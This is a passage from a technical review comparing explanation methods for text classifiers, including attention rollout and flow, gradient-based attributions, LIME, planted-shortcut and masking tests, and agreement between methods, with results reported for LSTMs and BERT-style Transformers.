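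Deleting the [SEP] column from a heat map and rescaling the rest can make a nearly idle head appear to focus on a word. For example, if a row has 0.90 on [SEP], 0.06 on "not" and 0.04 on "good", rescaling turns the last two into 0.60 and 0.40. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) also warns against drawing conclusions from word-to-word attention alone if special tokens matter to the prediction. They may matter in a fine-tuned classifier, because the separator's hidden vectors were among the most important in the DiffMask experiment on sentiment. The amount of attention on special tokens also depends on the data, since *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) found very little on [CLS] and [SEP] when BERT processed program code.

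### Rollout and flow

Weighting by length corrects a single layer, but by the upper layers the vector at "good" may contain information from the whole sentence. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two methods that trace attention back to the input tokens. Both average the weights over a layer's heads and give the residual connection half of the total:

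$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I.$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first, $\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}$. Each entry of the result is a sum over all paths between a final vector and an input token, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Explaining a [CLS] classifier requires only the [CLS] row.

Here is an invented example with two layers and the tokens [CLS], "not" and "good". Each cell lists the weights on these tokens, in that order.

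| Vector being computed | Raw attention | With the residual connection |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, [CLS] | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Layer 1, "not" | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 |
| Layer 1, "good" | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.40, 0.55 |
| Layer 2, [CLS] | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 |

The rollout scores are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{[CLS]:}\quad & 0.6\times0.60 + 0.1\times0.10 + 0.3\times0.05 = 0.385\\
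\text{“not”:}\quad & 0.6\times0.20 + 0.1\times0.80 + 0.3\times0.40 = 0.320\\
\text{“good”:}\quad & 0.6\times0.20 + 0.1\times0.10 + 0.3\times0.55 = 0.295
\end{aligned}
$$

In layer 2, the raw attention weight is 0.6 on "good" and 0.2 on "not". Rollout gives "not" a slightly higher score than "good", because the vector at "good" already contained much of "not" from layer 1.

Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the maximum flow from the final [CLS] vector to each input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. The three paths to "not" carry 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, for a total of 0.6. The three paths to "good" carry the same amounts, so the two words tie. Abnar and Zuidema likewise observed that flow spreads its scores over a set of important tokens without sharp distinctions.

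"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tests attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer Transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. In the last layer, the rank correlation with occlusion was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Agreement was much weaker for sentiment classification with DistilBERT on SST-2, where the correlations with gradients were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, too low to be useful for any of the three methods. The sentiment test used only 100 texts and did not include occlusion.

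Giving the residual connection a fixed weight of 0.5 is a weak point. Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) calculated that this assumption attributes 48.6% of an attention block's output to other tokens, compared with their own estimate of 18.8%. The choice of weight can change the ranking. If the residual connection in the example has a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5, "not" scores 0.123 and "good" scores 0.167, so "good" again ranks above "not".

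Modarressi and colleagues therefore kept the multiplication but replaced the attention weights with length-based scores for the encoder layer, including both of its normalisations. They found that the two normalisations counteract each other, so including only one would distort the scores.

Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward networks and gives the same explanation for every label, whether "negative" or "positive". Despite these limits, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists it as one of two standard attribution methods for Transformers, along with relevance propagation. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) interprets it more cautiously, as a description of how attention spreads information and not of how the hidden states evolve. Flow has been used less, partly because the computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

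### Adding gradients and relevance

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, made rollout depend on the label. They choose a label and compute two quantities for every attention weight: its gradient $\nabla A$ and its relevance $R$, which comes from a version of LRP. They multiply the two, set negative products to zero, average over the heads, and add the identity matrix for the residual connection:

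$$\bar A^{(l)} = I + \operatorname{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big(\nabla A^{(l)}\odot R^{(l)}\big)^{+}.$$

Multiplying these matrices across the layers and taking the [CLS] row gives the word scores. For example, if an attention weight on "good" has a relevance of 0.3 and a gradient of −0.5 for "negative", the product is −0.15, which is set to zero because it is negative. The weight can still count in the explanation for "positive", where its gradient may be above zero.

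Because the method sets negative products to zero, it cannot show which words count against a label. The positive products that remain are not necessarily supporting evidence either, since a negative gradient times a negative relevance is positive.

On BERT-base, Chefer and colleagues compared the 10 to 80 highest-scoring tokens in film reviews with passages that people had marked as reasons for the label. Their method matched these passages better than rollout, raw attention and the other methods tested, which is evidence that its explanations are plausible. They ran deletion tests only on an image Transformer, where removing the most relevant pixels first gave an average accuracy of 17.0% for their method, 20.1% for rollout and 24.0% for raw attention (lower is better). Their method gave 18.0% when it used only the last layer, so multiplying across layers added little to the gain from gradients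 and relevance.

### Which arguments apply to BERT

The argument about mixed hidden states is stronger for BERT because every BERT layer mixes information from different words again, whereas an LSTM classifier mixes it before a single attention layer.

The experiments with shuffled and adversarial weights are harder to apply to BERT. Changing the weights in an LSTM's attention layer does not change the hidden states. In BERT, changing the attention weights in layer 5, for example, changes the vectors in that layer and, through them, the queries, keys and attention weights of all later layers. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to treating the weights as independent of the model is therefore stronger for BERT. Layer 12 is the only layer where an experimenter could change the [CLS] row without changing any other vector that affects the label.

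Similar hidden states could also make BERT's attention weights less meaningful, but Mohankumar and colleagues tested only LSTMs. This is plausible for the last layers of a classifier, where Goyal and colleagues found that the vectors at different positions become more alike. The residual connection can also make BERT insensitive to its attention weights, because it preserves most of each vector regardless of what the attention heads add. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that this may be why discarding learned attention patterns did not reduce performance in several studies.

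*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested how a generative language model responds when an instruction forbids it to use a certain word. Where the pull towards the forbidden word was strong, average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 both when the model avoided the word and when it used it. Averaging over heads and layers could hide a few heads that differed. Still, the average attention weight on "not" is evidently a poor indicator of whether the negation had its intended effect.

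Some researchers still hold that attention can be one valid explanation among several. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) takes this view and uses attention weights over sentences to explain a model that predicts which laws apply to a case. It tests the weights by removing the highest-weighted sentences and observing the prediction. This test is sensible for any model with a single attention layer over sentences or words, provided that it also removes other sentences for comparison.

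Unlike the LSTM classifier, BERT has no single set of attention weights, so using them as an explanation requires choosing one of its 144 heads or a rule for combining them. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask the more basic question of why to rely on attention when other methods already measure the importance of input words. Methods that explain a classifier's label through gradients, relevance or occlusion at least start from the output. Attention weights are better suited to a narrower question, such as whether a particular head moves information from "not" to "good".

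## Tests of the same explanation method on both models

Explanation methods can disagree completely about a single prediction. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues give an example from a BERT classifier's prediction on one film review. Gradient norm ranked the word "eastwood" highest, gradient times input and LIME ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients ranked it in the middle. To find out which methods to trust on an LSTM and on BERT, they planted a known cause of the models' predictions in the training data.

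### Planted shortcuts

The planted rules use artificial tokens that never occur in the original texts. There are three kinds:

- **Single token:** "#0" anywhere in the text means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

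Bastings and colleagues sampled real texts, inserted the tokens at random positions and labeled the texts by the rule, regardless of their content. This made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, they also inserted only one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the models would have to use both.

Test accuracy shows that the models used the planted tokens. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, every LSTM and BERT model trained on the mixed data was right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time, so nothing else in these texts indicated the label. Training on the mixed data lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points.

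If a rule uses $k$ tokens, a good explanation should rank them in the top $k$ places. Over a test set $D$, precision is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\,\text{top}_k(x)\cap\text{planted}(x)\,|}{k}.$$

Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If a method puts one of two planted tokens first and the other fourth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 4.

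### Gradient methods that work on one model and fail on the other

The study used short film review sentences (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The LSTM had a single bidirectional layer with attention pooling. Each model had nine tests, one for each combination of the three datasets and three rules. The table gives precision on SST-2 for two of the rules, and the mean precision over all nine tests, calculated from the published figures.

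| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, all nine | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word or mask baseline | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
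| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

Gradient times input found the single token every time on the LSTM but only 29% of the time on BERT. The gradient norm was nearly perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it failed mainly when the rule needed two tokens. Its precision there was 0.50 and its mean rank was 11, in sentences of about 20 tokens, so it evidently tended to rank one planted token at the top and the other much further down. A developer who saw only "#1" highlighted would wrongly conclude that this token decides the label by itself.

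The reversal does not hold in every test. For the token-in-context rule on full film reviews, gradient times input had a precision of 0.35 on both models. Low precision can also result from near misses. On single tokens in the toxicity data, the LSTM's gradient norm had a precision of only 0.37 but a mean rank of 2.

LIME had the most even results across the two models, but it needs thousands of model runs per text. On BERT, its precision for ordered pairs in film reviews fell from 0.70 with 1,000 samples to 0.44 with 100. Its results also depended on which token replaced the missing words. On BERT, with the token-in-context rule on SST-2, LIME scored 0.88 with the unknown-word token and 0.62 with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning trains the unknown-word token but not the mask token.

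Small choices also affected the precision of the gradient methods. Averaging the entries of the gradient instead of taking its length reduced precision on BERT from 0.99 to about 0.4. For integrated gradients with a mask baseline, using the gradient of the probability instead of the logit reduced precision on single tokens in SST-2 from 0.71 to 0.48.

With a zero baseline, integrated gradients had exactly the same precision on BERT as gradient times input in all nine tests. This fits the problem with layer normalisation described earlier. If the whole embedding shrinks towards zero, the gradient grows longer but keeps its direction, so averaging it along the path changes the size of the scores but not their order.

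Bastings and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that residual connections make BERT's gradients less noisy. Less noise might explain why the gradient norm works better on BERT, but it cannot explain why gradient times input works worse there, since both methods use the same gradients. The cancellation at layer normalisation is a more likely reason for the worse results.

All these results come from one training run per model. The differences are too large to be due to the choice of test texts, but another LSTM might behave differently. The rules are also unusually simple, because a planted token always decides the label, while a word like "good" only makes a positive label more likely. The test doesn't show whether a method ranks the other words correctly.

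### Masking words and training again

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, worked without planted tokens. If a method finds the important words, hiding them should hurt a classifier more than hiding random words. They tested a bidirectional LSTM with attention pooling and RoBERTa on eight datasets, with five training runs each:

1. Train the classifier and score the words in every text.
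2. Replace the highest-scoring 10% of tokens with a mask token.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and measure its performance.
4. Score the remaining words with the new classifier, mask another 10%, and continue until every token is masked.

After retraining, masked texts are no longer unfamiliar to the classifier. Scoring the words again deals with redundancy. In "A great film. I loved it", for example, a classifier may use only "great". Once that word is masked, the retrained classifier can use "loved", and a faithful method should then pick it out. On medical records labelled for diabetes, the gradient norm did better than random masking only when the researchers repeated the scoring.

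Let $p(r)$ be the performance after masking a share $r$ of the tokens in order of importance, and $b(r)$ the performance after masking the same share at random. The summary score is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r)-p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r)-b(1)\big)\,dr}.$$

A score of zero means the method is no better than random. The table gives scores in percent for four datasets, including the sentence-pair dataset SNLI.

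| Dataset | LSTM, gradient norm | LSTM, gradient times input | LSTM, integrated gradients | RoBERTa, gradient norm | RoBERTa, gradient times input | RoBERTa, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| IMDB | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |

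The reversal appeared again on the two sentiment datasets, where gradient times input was better on the LSTM and the gradient norm was better on RoBERTa. On RoBERTa, the gradient norm also scored higher on the other six datasets, though not always by more than the margin of error. On the LSTM, the better of the two methods depended on the task, and the gradient norm was clearly better on SNLI and diabetes. Attention weights scored highest of the LSTM's four methods on SNLI, at 36.5, but only 15.7 on SST.

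Integrated gradients did well on sentiment in both models, even with a zero baseline. Madsen and colleagues scaled only the word vectors and left RoBERTa's position vectors unchanged, so the input to its first normalisation never shrank to zero. This may explain the apparent conflict with the shortcut results for BERT.

Madsen and colleagues argue that what they call class leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is in masking tests, but not more. The importance scores explain the correct label, so masking may remove "bad" from negative reviews but leave it in positive ones. A new classifier trained on the masked reviews can then learn that "bad" means positive.

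A more basic limit is that each round trains a new classifier, so the test measures whether a method works for a type of model and task, not whether it explains one trained model. Someone could probably also get a good score by masking words from a list of sentiment terms, without looking inside any model.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) includes masked texts in fine-tuning, so the model doesn't need to be retrained. It also checks at each step that the masked input still resembles the training data. This lets researchers test one particular model, but the method is for masked language models such as BERT, so it has not settled the comparison with LSTMs.

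### Masking words without training again

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova et al., 2020) compared an LSTM, BERT and a convolutional network without changing the trained classifiers. It used tweets, film reviews and e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people marked the words that justify each label. One test masked tokens in order of importance, 10% at a time, and measured the area under the performance curve. A smaller area indicates a better explanation because performance fell sooner.

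| Method | LSTM, e-SNLI | LSTM, tweets | BERT, e-SNLI | BERT, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 38.3 | 37.2 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| Gradient times input, averaged over entries | 49.5 | 48.7 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| Gradient times input, length of the vector | 38.0 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 37.0 |
| LIME | 51.9 | 55.0 | 48.1 | 42.2 |
| Occlusion | 54.7 | 48.7 | 55.2 | 52.2 |

Random orders scored about 56 on both datasets. The averaged version of gradient times input ranks words in the same order as the usual sum, because it divides every sum by the same number. It did badly on BERT, as in the other two studies, but here it also did worse than the gradient norm on the LSTM, so the order of the two methods did not reverse between the models.

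One possible reason is that neither model was retrained on masked texts. Most of the area under the curve comes from texts with many masked tokens, so a fall in performance may partly reflect how a model reacts to unfamiliar input. LIME's weak result on the LSTM is also hard to reconcile with its good result on planted shortcuts.

The LSTMs also differed. Bastings and colleagues, like Madsen and colleagues, used attention pooling, which gives every word a short path to the label. Atanasova and colleagues passed the LSTM's final output through three further layers. This could change the gradients considerably, but it can't be the whole explanation, because gradient times input also failed on the attention-pooling LSTM for SNLI.

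Atanasova and colleagues measured four other properties too:

- how well the explanations agree with the words people marked;
- how well they predict the model's confidence;
- whether models that process a text similarly also get similar explanations for it;
- whether texts that a model processes similarly get similar explanations.

Averaged over all five properties, gradient methods came first or second for every model and dataset. This average mixes faithfulness with plausibility, however.

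Their results for untrained models show why agreement with people is weak evidence. On e-SNLI, the gradient norm's agreement with the words people marked, measured as mean average precision, was 0.50 for the trained LSTM and 0.41 for one with random weights. For BERT, the figures were 0.62 and 0.26. On film reviews, the trained LSTM scored 0.108 and the untrained one 0.106. Much of the LSTM's agreement with people therefore did not come from what it had learned about the task. The film review LSTM was also a poor classifier, with an F1 score of 0.57 compared with 0.86 for BERT, so its results are weak evidence about LSTMs in general.

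### Language models trained on the same text

In the studies so far, the Transformers had far more pre-training than the LSTMs. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) avoids this difference by testing an LSTM and a Transformer trained on the same Wikipedia text. Both models predict the next word, so this Transformer is not BERT and neither model is a text classifier.

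Ding and Koehn used grammar to test explanation methods. After "the consultant that loves the parents", the verb should be singular. If the model predicts a singular verb, the explanation method should score "consultant" higher than "parents", and if the model wrongly predicts a plural, "parents" should score higher. A similar test concerns which noun determines a pronoun's gender. Because the choice of a verb also depends on its meaning, they replaced each model's output layer with a linear probe that predicts only number or gender.

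The table gives the share of cases in which the explanation passed. SmoothGrad averages gradients over 30 noisy copies of the input. All three methods multiply their gradients by the input to get one score per word.

| Method | LSTM, number | LSTM, gender in long texts | Transformer, number | Transformer, gender in long texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
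| SmoothGrad | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Gradient times input worked much better on the Transformer, the opposite of the result with planted shortcuts. In a preliminary study, Ding and Koehn also found that the vector norm did much worse than gradient times input. The gradient norm's success on BERT therefore doesn't extend to every Transformer and task. Gradient times input may have failed on BERT more because of BERT's own design, such as the normalisation of its embeddings, than because BERT is a Transformer.

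Ding and Koehn suspect that gradients fade over many time steps in the LSTM, since the gap between the models was especially wide on long texts. Fading may explain part of the gap for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but not the low scores for gradient times input. In the long texts, the noun closest to the pronoun always had the misleading gender, so a method that favoured nearby words should have easily passed the cases where the LSTM predicted the wrong gender. Gradient times input passed only 35% of these cases, so it must often have given the nearby noun a low or negative score.

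The researchers also replaced nouns with similar ones, such as "nun" with "woman", and checked whether the scores stayed the same. For sentences where the model predicted the verb correctly, the most consistent method was integrated gradients on the LSTM (correlation 0.74) and SmoothGrad on the Transformer (0.60). Consistency alone does not show that a method explains the model well, since a method that always highlights the first word would be perfectly consistent.

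### Agreement between methods

*Order in the Court*, by Michael Neely and colleagues, measured how much explanation methods agree on which words matter to a bidirectional LSTM and to DistilBERT, using 500 texts from each of five datasets. It compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which traces the difference from a baseline input back through the network) and two variants based on SHAP. The average Kendall's τ between methods was 0.43 on the LSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT.

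On SST-2, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a correlation of 0.87 on the LSTM and 0.05 on DistilBERT. LIME and integrated gradients also agreed less on DistilBERT (0.29) than on the LSTM (0.50), so DeepLIFT is not the only cause of the lower agreement.

*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) argues that rank correlation exaggerates disagreement between explanation methods. In its example, two methods both give "great" by far the highest score in "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great", but rank the six unimportant words in opposite orders. The rank correlation between their scores (Kendall's τ) is −0.43, while the Pearson correlation is 0.99.

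The difference between the models remained under Pearson correlation, which averaged 0.66 for the LSTM and 0.31 for DistilBERT on sentences labelled as subjective or objective. Jukić and colleagues then added a training penalty that keeps each hidden state close to its own word vector, which raised the averages to 0.88 and 0.57. This suggests that some of the disagreement in both models arises because hidden states mix information from different words. Agreement was also lower on texts that were easy for the model to learn than on ambiguous ones, so agreement is an even less reliable guide to which explanations to trust.

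More complex models may simply produce more disagreement between explanation methods. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports a similar trend for models of tabular data. Low agreement on BERT does not show that every method has failed. In the shortcut tests on BERT, the gradient norm was nearly perfect while gradient times input did badly, so the two would have disagreed even though one was right.

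Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement between methods should not be used to judge explanations, because several different rankings may be equally faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that disagreement is informative only if the methods measure the same quantity. It recommends first checking that the methods explain the same output, use the same baseline, split the text into the same units, and have run long enough to be accurate.

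### Why the studies conflict

For BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, the gradient norm did better than gradient times input fairly consistently across tests with planted shortcuts, masking and retraining. For LSTMs, gradient times input did better in most of the shortcut tests and on sentiment classification with retraining, but worse when Atanasova and colleagues masked words without retraining.

These tests have different standards for a correct explanation. Planted shortcuts test whether a method finds one decisive cause. In masking tests, a method scores well if it finds words whose removal lowers the model's performance, which may include several weaker causes. The grammar test is based on the assumption that a language model relies on particular nouns, although it may use other clues. A method can therefore do well on one test and badly on another without either result being wrong.

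None of the studies isolates the effect of architecture either. In the shortcut tests, the LSTM had 5.4 million parameters and the BERT model had 109 million. BERT also had extensive pre-training, while only the LSTM's word vectors were pre-trained. Ding and Koehn used the same training text for both models, but their LSTM had 3 layers and their Transformer had 16. Depth alone can affect the results. With integrated gradients, the QRNN, a recurrent model related to the LSTM, passed 80% of the number tests, while a shallower version passed 98%.

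Tokenisation also differs between the models, so masking 10% of a text removes words from an LSTM's input but often only parts of words from RoBERTa's. In the medical records that Madsen and colleagues used, texts averaged more than 2,200 tokens for the LSTM, but RoBERTa read only the first 512, so the explanations were of predictions based on different amounts of text. Planted tokens avoid part of this problem because the researchers added them to both vocabularies as whole units.

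A better comparison would train an LSTM and a Transformer of similar size on the same text, with the same tokeniser, and plant the same shortcuts in both. Including versions without pre-training would show how much of the difference comes from pre-training. The language models of Peters and colleagues, which shared a training corpus, would be a good starting point. The 2025 comparisons of relevance rules described earlier tested only Transformers, so they cannot show how the two architectures differ.

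### Do explanations help people predict a classifier?

A faithful explanation may still be of little use to its reader. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* with 173 participants and two classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They used BERT and logistic regression, a simple model that adds up word weights, but did not include an LSTM.

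Participants guessed the classifier's label for a review and then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence, without changing the experience it described. They saw highlighted words during 20 training reviews but not during 10 test reviews. The table gives the results for BERT.

| Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Fall in confidence, training | Fall in confidence, test |
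|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| Word weights from a linear copy of BERT | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| The same, plus a list of cue words | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

No explanation clearly helped people guess the label, even for logistic regression, whose weights describe the model exactly. Integrated gradients helped people edit reviews while the highlights were visible, but the benefit disappeared in the test. People edited highlighted words much more often than expected by chance, so they did pay attention to the highlights.

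Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, also found no clear benefit for text. For a film review classifier, LIME raised the accuracy of people's guesses by 1.0 percentage point, with a margin of error of 9.6 points, so a moderate benefit is still possible. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

The most useful aid in the study by Arora and colleagues was a list of 20 cue words for each label. Participants who had seen it changed BERT's prediction in 31.6% of test reviews, compared with 12.4% without an explanation. The researchers made the list by training a linear model to imitate BERT's predictions on about 13,700 other reviews. The model matched 88.2% of those predictions. This procedure needs no hidden states, gradients or attention weights, so a developer could use it the same way for an LSTM.
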